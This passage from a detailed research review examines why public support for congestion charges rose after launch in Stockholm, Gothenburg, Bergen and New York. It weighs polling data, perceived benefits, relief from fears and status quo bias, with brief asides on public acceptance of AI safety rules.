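Bergen differs from the other cities because its residents had been paying to enter the city since 1986. They were judging a new price for a familiar charge, and many had probably taken sides during decades of argument. The result is therefore better evidence about revising an existing charge than about introducing a first one. It also fits the 2013 poll on Stockholm's bypass, in which support for the extension was well below support for the charge that people already knew.

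Opposition in Bergen became more organised in the meantime. A protest movement called "Enough is enough!" demonstrated against the rush-hour price and the general cost of the tolls, and announced plans to run its own candidates in the 2019 city council election.

### New York

New York is the newest case and the hardest to interpret, because the Siena Research Institute changed its question at about the time the charge began. In December 2024 it asked voters whether they supported or opposed the charge. From March 2025 it asked whether the charge should "remain or be eliminated", after telling voters that Governor Hochul said the charge was working and should remain, and that President Trump called it an unfair tax on working commuters and wanted to eliminate it.

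The results below include everyone who answered. NY1 (2025) reported the December poll, and Siena Research Institute's *Early Look at 2026* (2025) lists the later ones. The polling firm Morning Consult ran the other survey, which appears in Partnership for New York City's *Poll* (2025).

| Poll of New York State voters | Question | In favour | Against | In the middle or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
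| Siena, December 2024 | Support or oppose | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| Morning Consult, early February 2025 | Support or oppose | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| Siena, March 2025 | Remain or be eliminated | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| Siena, May 2025 | Remain or be eliminated | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| Siena, June 2025 | Remain or be eliminated | 37% | 44% | 19% |

Between December and March, the share in favour rose by four points and the share against fell by eleven. Streetsblog NYC (2025) added the two together and called it a 15-point swing towards the charge. But a voter could dislike the charge and still see no point in removing it once it was running. She would have counted as an opponent in December, and could have chosen "remain" or a middle answer in March without changing her view. Naming the two politicians could also have affected the answers, since some respondents would have been choosing between Hochul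 and Trump as much as judging the charge.

The Morning Consult survey shows how much support can depend on the question asked. Only 27% of its 1,203 respondents supported the charge, yet 59% said President Trump should allow it to continue. The same people answered both questions, so experience cannot explain the 32-point gap, which is more than twice the swing that Streetsblog reported. The second question also raised whether Washington should overrule the state, and may have won over people who cared more about that than about traffic. The Partnership for New York City, which published the survey, is a business group that favours the charge.

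Answers to the same question changed only modestly. The share in favour of keeping the charge rose from 33% in March to 37% in June, which is within the June poll's margin of error of 4.4 points. Support for the charge barely moved between December and early February, when drivers had four weeks' experience of it. A Quinnipiac poll in March found 41% in favour and 54% against, according to Streetsblog NYC (2025). Support was 12 points higher than in Siena's December statewide poll and nine points higher than the 32% Siena found in New York City, but opposition was no lower than in the statewide poll. Two pollsters with different methods can easily differ by several points when opinion is stable.

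Statewide polls also include millions of people who rarely or never drive into Manhattan. Voters in the city itself opposed the charge by 56% to 32% in December but preferred to keep it by 42% to 35% in March. In the city's suburbs, 58% still wanted to eliminate it in June and 29% wanted to keep it. In the Morning Consult survey, 66% of people who drove into the zone at least a few times a week supported the charge. That group must have been a small part of the sample, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it was far above the 27% for the state as a whole.

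By the middle of 2025, most polls suggested that opposition had softened, but none had found a majority of the state's voters in favour of the charge. Siena Research Institute's March 2026 poll, *Hochul Lead Over Still Largely Unknown Blakeman Drops 7 Points to 47-34%* (2026), reported no result on the charge.

The charge survived its first year, and *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing* (Trotter, 2026) describes the governor celebrating its anniversary. The MTA reported that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone that year, a reduction of 11%.

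### The cities that never got an "after"

Most lists of congestion charges leave out places that considered a charge but did not introduce one. Voters in Edinburgh and Manchester rejected planned charges in referendums, before anyone had paid them. Hong Kong studied electronic charging in the 1980s, then dropped the idea. Börjesson and Kristoffersson noted in 2014 that Copenhagen and Helsinki had not introduced a charge either, despite heavy congestion.

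Opinion after a congestion charge starts can only be measured in cities that introduced one, and those may be the cities where a charge was most likely to please people. They may have worse traffic, better trains or more trusted governments than the cities that gave up on a charge. If so, an average based on them will be too high for a city chosen at random.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose ten cities plan a charge. Support would rise by 30 points after the start in five of them and not at all in the other five, an average of 15 points. If four of the cities where support would rise go ahead, but only one of the others does, the average rise among running schemes is 24 points. Researchers who measured opinion perfectly in those five schemes would still overstate the average rise across all ten cities by nine points.

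Edinburgh and Manchester voted without having experienced a charge, so their results don't show that experience fails to change minds. They voted at the stage when support is lowest on Goodwin's curve. Stockholm's charge would probably have lost a referendum in 2005 as well, with 34% in favour, and Gothenburg's would have done even worse just before its launch. If those two cities had voted before introducing their charges, they would now be counted as failures too, and nobody would know that support would have risen afterwards.

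Plans also fail for reasons other than public hostility. Börjesson and Kristoffersson cite a finding that 67% of the public supported an earlier New York plan that never went ahead. The more often cities drop out for reasons unrelated to how residents would have reacted, the less their absence distorts the average.

Cities that started charging and then stopped are stronger evidence against a general rule. Lyon briefly had a charge in 1997, and Hess and Börjesson report that the city abolished it because of negative public opinion. London's western extension is another example, although its removal was a political decision, not a measure of opinion.

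*Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* argues that academics have concentrated on the successes, which adds another source of selection bias. Stockholm's surveys cover seven years partly because the charge was still in place. Lyon's charge did not last long enough to produce a comparable series.

### How large the typical shift is

Five cases have figures from both before and after the charge began. The comparison here uses the last survey before the charge and one from roughly the first year, and leaves out people who were undecided or in the middle. The share in support rose by about 38 points in Bergen in the 1980s, 19 in Stockholm, 17 in Gothenburg and nine in New York State. It did not rise in Bergen in 2016. The median change was 17 points.

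That is probably too high as a forecast for the next city. The Bergen figure from the 1980s depends on newspaper polls, and New York's could be entirely due to the new question. Gothenburg's referendum suggests surveys there overstated support by several points. The selection problem is another reason to lower the forecast. A rise of 10 to 15 points in the first year is a more cautious estimate for a city that goes ahead with a charge, though anything from no change to a 20-point rise would be unsurprising. This is a judgement from a handful of dissimilar cases, and one good study of another city could change it.

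The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Support rose after charging began in nearly every city that researchers have examined, though for several only the direction is known. None of the five cases shows a clear fall in the first year. Later changes are less predictable. Support fell in Gothenburg but rose another 15 points in Stockholm between 2006 and 2011.

A typical rise would also not guarantee a majority. If a third of people who have an opinion supported a charge at the start, between 43% and 48% would support it after a year. Support for Stockholm's charge passed 50% within four months and stayed above it, and support for Bergen's first toll ring reached 50% within a year. Support for Gothenburg's charge reached 50% in a survey, but the charge then lost the vote. In New York, statewide support had not reached 50% by June 2025.

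As before, "DK" stands for "don't know".

| City | Before | After | Wording | Type of survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 43% in 2004, 34% in 2005, DK excluded | 53% in 2006, 65% in 2007, 68% in 2011, DK excluded | How would you vote in a referendum? | Repeated cross-section, six surveys | 53% voted to keep the charge in 2006; still running |
| Bergen, 1986 toll ring | 13% for, 54% against, DK counted | 50% for, 36.5% against within a year, DK counted | For or against the toll ring | Newspaper polls | Ring stayed in place |
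| London | Opposition, no percentage | Higher support, no percentage | Varied | Operator's reports and academic research | Original zone kept; western extension dropped in 2011 |
| Milan | No percentage | Higher support, no percentage | Not comparable | Master's thesis | Charge introduced |
| Gothenburg | 33% in 2012, DK excluded | 50% in 2013, DK excluded | How would you vote on the charge and the infrastructure package? | Repeated cross-section, two postal surveys | 55% to 57% voted to abolish it in 2014; council kept it; support declining by 2016 |
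| Bergen, 2016 rush-hour price | 3.85 on a scale of 1 to 7, DK excluded | 3.78, DK excluded | Positive or negative about the scheme | Repeated cross-section, five telephone surveys | No change in opinion; protest movement formed |
| New York State | 29% in December 2024, DK counted | 37% in June 2025, DK counted | Changed from "support or oppose" to "remain or be eliminated" | Repeated cross-section of registered voters | Still running after a year |
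| Lyon, 1997 | No figure | No figure | None | None | Abolished after a short period |
| Edinburgh and Manchester | Majority against | None | Public vote on the plan | Public votes | Never started |

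## Did people change their minds because they saw benefits?

The most common explanation for the rise in support is that people saw the charge work. Goodwin explained his curve this way, and Eliasson notes that most political commentators in Stockholm did too. In one version of this explanation, traffic improved more than people had expected, and in the other, the harms they had feared, such as packed trains or an unaffordable commute, never happened.

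If people came to support the charge because they noticed an improvement themselves and credited the charge for it, support for a rule without such a visible benefit is unlikely to rise as much. Many AI safety rules aim to prevent rare disasters, so people would see no benefit on an ordinary day.

### Who should change their mind, and when

If people changed their minds because the benefits were better than expected, only those who conclude that the charge cut congestion should become more favourable. Drivers who often cross the boundary see the most of the traffic and have the most time to gain, so their opinions should change most. Opinion should also shift early, because traffic in Stockholm fell at once, and stop shifting when traffic settles.

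If relief changed people's opinions, the biggest shift should be among those who expected to suffer, mostly frequent payers but also some train passengers who expected crowding. They should change their minds within a few months, as they settle into a new routine. Neither version predicts a further rise in support years later, or any rise among people who never pay and think the charge achieved nothing.

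### Support rose without belief in Stockholm

Eliasson's surveys can be used to test these predictions. In the first five, respondents said how much the charge would reduce, or had reduced, queues on the roads into the inner city and on the streets within it. They could answer "to a large extent", "to some extent" or "not at all" for each, and Eliasson classified each person by the more favourable of the two answers. He also divided respondents by self-interest into people without a car, car owners who never paid the charge, those who sometimes paid and those who often paid. Combining these four groups with the three levels of belief gives twelve segments.

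He then held support within each segment at its 2004 level and let only the sizes of the segments change. If people had changed their minds because they had started to believe in the charge, or because they paid less than before, the changes in segment size should account for most of the rise in support. They accounted for only a small part of it.

A smaller version, with only the three belief groups and a start in 2005, shows how the arithmetic works. In 2005, 63% of people who expected a large reduction in congestion supported the charge, as did 35% of those who expected some reduction. Total support was 34%, which implies that only about 6% of those who expected no reduction were in favour:

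0.19 × 63 + 0.59 × 35 + 0.22 × 6 ≈ 34

To find out what changing beliefs would have done by themselves, keep the three support levels and put in the group sizes from 2006:

0.31 × 63 + 0.53 × 35 + 0.17 × 6 ≈ 39

Changes in beliefs alone would have raised support by about five points, but support rose by 19. The table repeats the calculation for later years. Support excludes "don't know" answers, and the predictions correct for group sizes that do not add up to exactly 100%.

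| Believed reduction in congestion | Support in 2005 | Group size, 2005 | Group size, 2006 | Group size, 2007 | Group size, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 63% | 19% | 31% | 31% | 22% |
| Some | 35% | 59% | 53% | 55% | 53% |
| None | about 6% | 22% | 17% | 14% | 24% |
| **Support predicted from beliefs alone** | | 34% | 39% | 40% | 34% |
| **Actual support** | | 34% | 53% | 65% | 68% |

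By 2011, beliefs about the charge were roughly back where they had been in 2005, while support had doubled. Eliasson's own calculation starts in 2004, when people were more optimistic about the charge than in 2005, so changed beliefs can explain even less of the increase in support.

Almost all of the rise therefore happened within the groups. Support rose from 63% to about 90% among people who saw a large reduction, and from 35% to a peak of 77% among those who saw some. It more than tripled from its lowest point even among people who said the charge had no effect. That group was about the same size in 2011 as in 2005, so a change in its membership is less likely to have produced the increase.

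The timing doesn't fit the benefits explanation either. Between April 2006 and December 2007, support rose by 12 points while the share of people who saw a large reduction stayed at 31%. The charge was suspended for about a year during that period, so residents could compare the roads with and without it, but their answers about its effect hardly changed. By 2010 only 15% saw a large reduction, although the measured effect on traffic had lasted.

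Eliasson suspects people had lost their point of comparison. In any year, 20–25% of the workforce change jobs or start work, and 15–20% of the population move house. After five years, few people would still be making the same trip as before the charge.

### Frequent payers came round too

Dividing respondents by how often they paid raises a second problem for the explanation.

| Group | Support in 2005 | Support in 2006 | Support in 2011 | Saw a large reduction in 2005 | Saw a large reduction in 2006 | Saw a large reduction in 2011 |
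|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No car | 62% | 77% | 83% | 25% | 45% | 31% |
| Car, never pays | 32% | 53% | 69% | 19% | 32% | 22% |
| Sometimes pays | 24% | 44% | 63% | 16% | 27% | 21% |
| Often pays | 15% | 30% | 53% | 14% | 15% | 15% |

Frequent payers were on the roads most, yet the share of them who saw a large reduction barely changed. Their support still doubled within four months of the start. Belief rose most among people without a car, who had the least chance to notice shorter queues. Some of them may have been following the newspapers, where the share of articles favourable to the charge rose from 3% before the trial to 42% during it.

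The increase among frequent payers is probably somewhat overstated. The 2005 survey defined the group as people who would have paid often if they kept their existing habits, while the 2006 survey defined it as people who had actually paid. Drivers who gave up the trip had therefore left the group, and those who remained may have been the ones who valued faster roads most. The 2011 survey also counted anyone who crossed the boundary a few times a week as a frequent payer. But support rose by 37 points among car owners who never paid, almost exactly as much as among frequent payers, so these changes of definition cannot be the main reason for the increase.

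Eliasson's test has two limits. The belief questions covered only congestion, so a person who noticed cleaner air but no change in the queues would count as seeing no benefit. Eliasson also acknowledges that people who answered "to some extent" may have meant more by it in 2007 than in 2005, which would hide some growth in belief within the middle group. Neither limit easily explains why support rose so much in every group.

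Even five points may be too many, because support for a charge may lead people to believe that it works, instead of the reverse. People who come to like the charge for some other reason may then start to say that it works. The surveys contain slight evidence of this. Before anyone had seen the charge's effect, the people most sceptical about it were those who expected to pay often.

### Harms that did not arrive

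Eliasson's calculation has no measure of fear, so it cannot test whether relief changed people's minds. Relief is still a plausible explanation, because before the trial people expected crowded trains, jams on the ring roads and technical failures, and these problems did not occur.

Drivers also adapted largely without noticing. In spring 2006, 24% of car owners said they crossed the boundary less often because of the charge. Their answers imply that car trips fell by 5–10%, but private trips actually fell by about 30%, so drivers failed to notice around three-quarters of the change in their own behaviour. They could easily have dreaded that change in advance, but it can't have hurt much if they barely noticed it. Eliasson accepts that relief played some part, but doubts that it could produce such a large and lasting rise in support both among people who paid often and among people who never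 paid.

The evidence on relief is better in Gothenburg, where Schuitema, Jakobsson Bergstad and colleagues surveyed the same 4,738 people twice before the charge began and once afterwards (*The road to acceptance*, 2016). Respondents found the system easier to use than they had expected and reported fewer bad consequences. Their attitudes also improved.

However, value-expressive beliefs, which concern how well the charge expresses a person's own values, explained the change in attitude better than these practical discoveries did. Schuitema and colleagues conclude that attitudes to the charge rested more on emotions and values than on specific expected outcomes. The panel data therefore show that fears faded, but not that this was the main reason people changed their minds.

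A smaller Gothenburg panel supports the same conclusion. For *The Gothenburg congestion charge scheme*, Andersson and Nässén (2016) sent a survey to 3,500 car owners before the charge and again a year later. Every group studied had become more favourable to the charge, especially people who had changed how they commuted, but no group showed a significant change in satisfaction with travel. These results fit poorly with the idea that people changed their minds because their journeys improved. They fit relief better, since someone who expected a worse commute and ended up with an equally good one would have reason to drop her objection.

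Franklin, Eliasson and colleagues (2016) quantified both versions in *Scandinavian Toll Cordons' Effects*, using the two postal surveys that recorded Gothenburg's 17-point rise. They estimated how strongly attitudes to the charge depended on beliefs about its effects, the amount people paid and their views on related issues. They then calculated how much each change between the surveys could have contributed to the rise.

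People believed less in the charge's benefits after it started, so better-than-expected benefits explain none of the rise in support. They also believed less in its harms, which could account for up to 9% of the change in attitude. If the same percentage applies to the share of people supporting the charge, that is about 1.5 points of the 17-point rise. Franklin and colleagues think the true figure is lower, because people who have come to like a charge may also play down its harms. Improvements to public transport, partly funded by the charge, contributed about 2%.

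Gothenburg had little congestion to relieve, so these results say more about relief than about what large benefits can do.

### Places with larger or clearer benefits

Opinion sometimes changes more in cities where traffic improves more. *Essays in the Economics of Transportation* (Yang, 2025) compares London and New York. Average speeds in central London rose by 28% after the congestion charge began, and the transport agency's tracking survey found that support rose from under 40% the month before to 57% the month after. In New York, driving times fell by 2–10%, and support rose by only three points in Yang's surveys. But the two cities also differ in politics, public transport and the price of the charge. Support also rose nearly as much in Gothenburg as in London, although the benefits there were much smaller.

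*Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* compared the change in support in different boroughs of Bergen with the change in delays on the main roads serving them. The northern suburbs had the largest fall in delays after rush-hour pricing began in 2016, and the largest rise in support. The west gained least and had the largest rise in opposition. The benefits explanation predicts this pattern, even though citywide support did not rise.

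The comparison with delays has little statistical power because it covers only four areas. If the changes in support had been assigned to those areas at random, both extremes would still have matched one time in twelve. The drop in support in the western borough of Laksevåg was borderline significant, and the increases in the north and south could easily be due to chance. The only borough with a clearly significant change was Arna, which had just 101 respondents and is not part of the comparison.

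Bergen's first toll ring fits the explanation better, though nobody tested it there. Larsen, who published the 1980s polls, thought opinion improved because the queues people had feared at the toll booths did not form and the authorities could point to new roads.

New York offers the most direct test of personal benefit. Yang surveyed people in and around the city in October 2024 and again in February 2025, a month after the congestion charge began. Some people answered both surveys. Among all respondents, including those who were neutral or unsure, support rose from 38% to 41% and opposition fell from 41% to 33%. She then used driving data to identify which respondents' commutes had become faster.

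After the charge started, those people were about ten points more likely than others to say that their commute had improved, but they were no more likely to support the charge. Their support was an estimated one point lower, with a margin of error of around 14 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

This survey gives more support to the idea that people were relieved the charge affected them less than they had feared. Before it started, 16% of respondents in the metropolitan area expected it to make their commute worse, but only 4% said afterwards that it had. They also overestimated how much they would have to change, since 20% expected to commute by car once the charge was in force and 33% did. Part of that gap may be due to the price, which was still $15 when people made their predictions but $9 when they had to pay. Yang's model of travel choices suggests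 that the lower price was not the whole reason, though her estimates are imprecise.

### Learning to accept a charge in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment can show whether people can learn from experience that a charge is good for them. In *Learning to accept welfare‑enhancing policies*, Janusch, Kroll and colleagues (2020) put players in groups of six and had them choose repeatedly between two routes. Route A took five minutes for a single driver and one minute more for each additional driver. Route B always took 12 minutes. A minute was worth between 2 and 12 tokens, depending on the player.

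Without a charge, everyone does best on Route A, which then takes ten minutes and costs the group 420 tokens in lost time. A charge of 21 tokens gives the three players whose time is worth least a reason to switch to Route B, and the cost of lost time falls to 339 tokens. Some groups got all of the revenue back, which left everyone better off, while others got back only 40%, which left some players worse off. For example, a player whose time is worth 4 tokens a minute bears a cost of 40 tokens without the charge. If the refund is divided equally, that player's cost with the charge is 37.5 tokens after a full refund and 43.8 after a partial one.

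Players voted three times on whether the last stage should have a charge: before playing, after experiencing congestion, and after playing with the charge. Approval was highest in the third vote, especially among players who gained. Some players initially voted against their own financial interest, but most voted in line with it by the end. Learning took time because the charge worked badly for the first few rounds.

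Janusch and colleagues show that experience can correct a mistaken expectation. But their players could compare their costs in tokens with and without the charge, which is far better information than a driver has. This kind of learning should also turn people against a charge if they lose from it. In Stockholm, frequent payers became much more favourable, although the typical driver pays more in congestion charges than the time he saves is worth to him. Something other than a correct calculation of personal benefit must have changed many of their minds.

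### What information can and cannot replace

If people came to support the charge because they learned that it worked, a government could tell them so in advance. Frondel, Helmers and Sommer (2025), in *Fostering the Acceptance of Congestion Charges*, tested this approach in an online survey of 15,822 people in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Poland, Spain and the UK in late 2022. One randomly chosen group read that charges had reduced traffic problems in other cities. Another read that support had risen in cities such as Stockholm and Gothenburg after the charge began. A control group read neither. All three groups then said whether they approved of a congestion charge.

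In the published result, relative to the control group, information about effectiveness raised acceptance by 9.3% and news that opinion in other cities had become more favourable raised it by 7.1%. These are percentage points, and the exact figures are for the UK, where approval was 34.0% in the control group, 43.3% among people who read about effectiveness and 41.2% among those who read about public opinion. In five of the other countries, the gains were between six and ten points for effectiveness and between three and nine for public opinion. In Poland, approval was about four points lower with the effectiveness message and one point lower with the public opinion message. The simple average across the seven countries is a gain of 6.5 points for effectiveness and five for public opinion.

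A gain of nine points would be enough to cancel the pre-launch dip in Stockholm, but it might not last, because respondents answered straight after reading a one-sided message about a hypothetical charge. Price mattered more than either message. When Frondel and colleagues asked Britons whether they would pay a specific daily amount, 46.5% were willing to pay £2 but only 23.7% would pay £10.

Bad news shifts opinion at least as much as good news. In her February survey, Yang told one random group that a drive from New Jersey to Midtown Manhattan had fallen from 18 minutes to 13. She told another that a route outside the charging zone had slowed from 30 minutes to 34. The good news raised support by nine points among people who had not been in favour. The bad news cut it by 14 points among supporters in her detailed results, though she gives the figure as ten in her introduction. Across all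 respondents, the bad news lowered support by ten points, while the five-point gain from the good news could have been chance. An information campaign might therefore achieve very little if it prompts opponents to publicise the slower roads.

These experiments show that beliefs can change support, but not that they caused the rise in support in cities with a charge. Stockholm's surveys suggest that beliefs there changed too little to have caused it.

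Information can tell people about effects they could never observe themselves, such as those on traffic across a whole city, but it is a poor substitute for experiencing how a congestion charge affects their own week. *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* (2009) concludes that opinion changed mainly because personal experience gave people a new understanding of what the charge meant for their own well-being, and less because they better understood its concrete effects. This suggests that a trial may persuade more people than a leaflet. It is also a more favorable view of relief than Eliasson's, and the surveys do not show which is right.

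### How much of the rise benefits explain

Better-than-expected reductions in congestion explain about a quarter of the rise in support in Stockholm during the first four months, and almost none of the rise by 2011. They explain none of the rise in Gothenburg, where fading fears and better public transport together account for about a tenth at most. A reasonable estimate is that benefits and fading fears explain between a tenth and a third of a typical first-year rise, and less of any later rise. The upper end allows for benefits other than shorter queues, and for any fading of fears in Stockholm, which nobody measured.

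That estimate comes from charges that worked. Traffic or delays fell in Stockholm, Gothenburg, Bergen and New York, and researchers have not been able to track opinion under a charge that plainly failed. The estimate therefore does not show that support would have risen as much if the roads had stayed full. The growth of opposition in western Bergen and the reaction of New York's supporters to news of one slower route both suggest that a failed charge would have lost support.

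## Status quo bias and the other explanations

Changed beliefs about benefits and harms explain at most a third of a typical first-year rise in support. Researchers who studied Gothenburg attribute most of the rise to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an arrangement because it is already in place. If they are right, rules without visible benefits could gain support, including AI safety rules meant to prevent rare disasters. But the term "status quo bias" covers two mechanisms, and the evidence is much better for one than for the other.

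### The original experiments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, a person inherits cash from a great-uncle and chooses between four investments. In other versions, the inheritance is already mostly in one of the four, and the heir can keep it there or switch at an insignificant cost. When the inheritance was cash, 32% of students chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% when it was already in those bonds and 21% when it was in another investment. These groups were small (28, 19 and 92 students, respectively), but the same order appeared for 46 of the 66 options in the main experiments.

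They summarised the results in two equations. Let N be the share of people who choose an option when nothing is yet in place.

- If the option is already in place, 0.17 + 0.83N choose it.
- If something else is in place, 0.83N choose it.

An option therefore gains about 17 percentage points by becoming the status quo. If 40% of people would choose a congestion charge on neutral terms, the equations give 33% support while it is a proposal and 50% once it is running. Those match the shares in the Gothenburg surveys before and after the charge began. The exact match is a coincidence, because the equations describe students making hypothetical choices with no money at stake. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also give a political example, in which incumbency turns an even race into a 59% to 41% win, but they offer it only as a metaphor. Still, a bias as large as the one in their experiments would be enough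 to produce a rise like Gothenburg's.

They also found the bias in real decisions, when Harvard employees chose health plans and when university teachers divided their pension savings between shares and bonds. More recently, *Revisiting status quo bias* (Xiao, Lam and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the questionnaire scenarios in two experiments with just over 300 Americans each. It found strong support for the bias in three scenarios, but not in a choice of car colour.

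### Two versions of the bias

One version relies on loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Suppose a person gains g from the charge, in saved time and other benefits, and pays c. She counts losses λ times as much as gains, where λ is greater than 1. Before the charge starts, she counts c as a loss and g as a gain, so she favours introducing it only if g is greater than λc. Once the charge is running, ending it would save her c but take away g, so she favours keeping it if λg is greater than c.

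Suppose λ = 2, c = 2 and g = 1.5. Before the charge starts, she compares a gain of 1.5 with a loss that feels like 4, so she opposes it. Afterwards, she compares a saving of 2 from scrapping it with a loss that feels like 3, so she wants to keep it. She has switched sides without changing any belief, even though the charge costs her more than it gives her. Everyone whose gain lies between c/λ and λc will switch, which here means anyone who pays 2 and gains between 1 and 4.

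In the other version, which Hess and Börjesson call status quo acceptance, people accept what exists whatever its benefits. A simple model uses s for the advantage a person gives to any existing arrangement. She favours introducing the charge if g − c is greater than s, and keeping it if g − c is greater than −s. With s = 1, the person in the example switches again, because her net result of −0.5 is below 1 but above −1.

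Her case therefore cannot show which mechanism is at work, but people with less at stake can.

| Person | Loss aversion (λ = 2) | Status quo acceptance (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 2, gains 1.5 | Opposes, then supports | Opposes, then supports |
| Pays nothing, gains 0.5 | Supports both times | Opposes, then supports |
| Pays 0.5, gains nothing | Opposes both times | Opposes, then supports |
| Pays nothing, gains nothing | Indifferent both times | Opposes, then supports |

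Loss aversion would concentrate the change in support among people who both pay the charge and gain from it, whereas acceptance of the status quo would also raise support among people who never pay and people who think the charge achieves nothing.

Researchers can also compare how strongly payments affect opinion before and after the charge starts. Under loss aversion, people weight each krona they pay by λ before the start and by 1 afterwards. If λ = 2, the link between paying a lot and opposing the charge should halve, and the link between saving time and supporting it should double. Under status quo acceptance, both links stay the same and support rises by a similar amount for everybody.

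### The evidence favours acceptance over loss aversion

In Stockholm, support for the congestion charge rose almost equally among car owners who never paid it and those who often did. It also rose among people who thought the charge had no effect. Loss aversion doesn't explain why these people became more supportive, because they didn't think the charge had saved them any time that they could lose.

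The Gothenburg results are similar. Franklin and colleagues found much the same change in opinion among drivers, environmentalists and public transport users, and the amount people paid affected their opinion equally before and after charging began. They conclude that loss aversion in the strict sense played no part.

Loss aversion is an unlikely explanation in New York too. By Cook and colleagues' figures, the average driver into the zone saved time worth about $1.90 and paid $7.90. Loss aversion would turn that driver into a supporter only if losses counted more than four times as much as gains.

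A broader form of loss aversion might pass these tests, but if g and c can include anything a person cares about, it would fit almost any pattern of opinion. For example, a woman without a car could have seen the charge beforehand as a cost to poorer neighbours, and could later regard cleaner air as something she would lose if the charge ended.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that people can favor the status quo even when they have no loss to fear. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found this bias in questions with no obvious gains or losses, such as how to divide a safety budget, and concluded that it is consistent with loss aversion but not solely due to it. Xiao and colleagues found the bias again in the budget question.

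One reason people may favour an arrangement just because it exists is that they want their opinions to fit their behaviour. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, who paid people either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task had been fun. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20, apparently because $1 was too little to justify what they had said. People also find reasons for choices that others impose on them. A driver who pays the charge every morning may likewise conclude that she finds it reasonable.

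### How researchers attributed the Gothenburg rise

Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, analysed the two Gothenburg surveys to find out why support rose. They conclude that status quo bias was the main reason, and that none of the change came from benefits being larger than people had expected.

The research team presented the questionnaire as a general survey about traffic, to avoid attracting only people with strong views on the charge. The questionnaire asked respondents how they would vote and how far they agreed with statements such as "Taxes are too high".

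Franklin and colleagues, who include Börjesson and Eliasson, attribute at most 9% of the change to fading fears, 2% to better public transport and about 11% to shifts in related attitudes. For example, average agreement that taxes were too high fell from 4.5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect that this was part of a longer drift towards left-wing and green parties and had little to do with the charge. The three causes add up to at most 22%, which leaves at least 78%, or about 13 of the 17 points, for status quo bias.

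Hess and Börjesson reached the same conclusion with a different model. Using surveys from Gothenburg, Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon, they estimated each respondent's underlying attitudes to the environment, taxation, equality, and the use of prices to allocate scarce resources. They combined these attitudes with how often the person pays, or would pay, to produce a score. Four thresholds divide the scores into the five possible answers, from "certainly no" to "certainly yes".

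In Gothenburg, the attitudes and payments influenced the vote in much the same way in both years, but the thresholds fell by between 0.6 and 0.8. In 2012 a person needed a score above 0.91 to answer "probably yes", and in 2013 a score of 0.28 was enough. Leaving aside the random element in the model, someone with a score of 0.5 would have gone from "undecided" to "probably yes" with the same attitudes, as status quo acceptance predicts.

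The model's results warrant some caution because women had greener attitudes than men in 2012 but less green attitudes in 2013. A real reversal within a year is hard to believe, so the two samples may have differed in ways the model did not capture.

The comparison between cities points in the same direction. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014), an earlier study of Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon, found much higher support in Stockholm even after controlling for other influences.

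These papers provide less independent confirmation than the same number of unrelated studies would, because Börjesson worked on all three analyses of the Gothenburg rise and all three use the same pair of surveys.

### A remainder, not a measurement

None of these analyses measured status quo bias directly. Franklin and colleagues subtracted the effects of the causes they could estimate and attributed the remaining, "inexplicable" change to status quo bias. The fall in thresholds is also unexplained, because it shows that people with the same attitudes gave more favourable answers but not why.

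The unexplained part of the shift could also include anything else that moved most people by a similar amount. Newspaper coverage of the charge may have become more favorable, or supporters may have become more willing to return the questionnaire. Another possible explanation, given in *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial*, is that people gained a new understanding of how the charge affected their own well-being. A survey that asks about traffic, costs and taxes could easily miss that.

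Some of the remainder of the Gothenburg rise may not be due to bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that sticking with the status quo is rational if switching is costly or the alternative is uncertain. Both considerations favour a congestion charge more after it starts. A voter who objects to the cost of cameras and computers has a good argument before the city buys them but a weaker one afterwards. She may also prefer a scheme she knows to one she had to imagine, even if her best guess about its effects has not changed.

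Status quo bias doesn't easily explain the result of Stockholm's referendum. The authorities had switched off the congestion charge before the vote, so having no charge was the status quo again, yet 53% of the city's voters backed the charge. Perhaps they had come to see it as normal and the months without it as an interruption. If not, something other than status quo bias had won them over.

In New York, Yang found that people became more familiar with the charge and knew more about it after it began, but support rose by only three points. This also fits poorly with status quo acceptance, which would predict a larger rise unless people did not yet regard the charge as settled. They may not have, since it was a month old and President Trump wanted to eliminate it.

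A direct test of status quo bias has to change which policy exists while keeping everything else the same. Moleman, van Wee and Kroesen (2024), in *The role of status quo bias in controversial transport policies*, did this by asking 305 people to imagine a country planning to change how it charged drivers. For a randomly chosen half, the country had a fixed road tax averaging €47 a month and wanted to replace it with a charge of 7 cents per kilometre. For the others, the country wanted to switch from the per-kilometre charge to the fixed tax. A separate group of 161 people answered similar questions about the speed limit on a street. Participants gave all ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

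| Policy | Average rating when already in place | Average rating when proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed road tax | 4.76 | 4.25 |
| Charge per kilometre | 4.70 | 4.69 |
| 30 km/h limit | 5.78 | 5.30 |
| 50 km/h limit | 3.60 | 2.60 |

Three of the four policies were more popular when they were the status quo. The exception was the per-kilometre charge, the closest of the four to a congestion charge. Judging from the figures, the margin of error for that comparison is about 0.4 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but probably not one as large as the fixed tax's.

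Moleman and colleagues conclude that status quo bias affects opinion on road pricing, but their results support this for only one of the two ways of charging. The participants came from students' social networks and were unusually young and educated. They always rated the existing policy first, which may have influenced their answers. They also only imagined that a charge had been in place for years, which is a poor substitute for having paid it.

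### Acceptance of what seems inevitable

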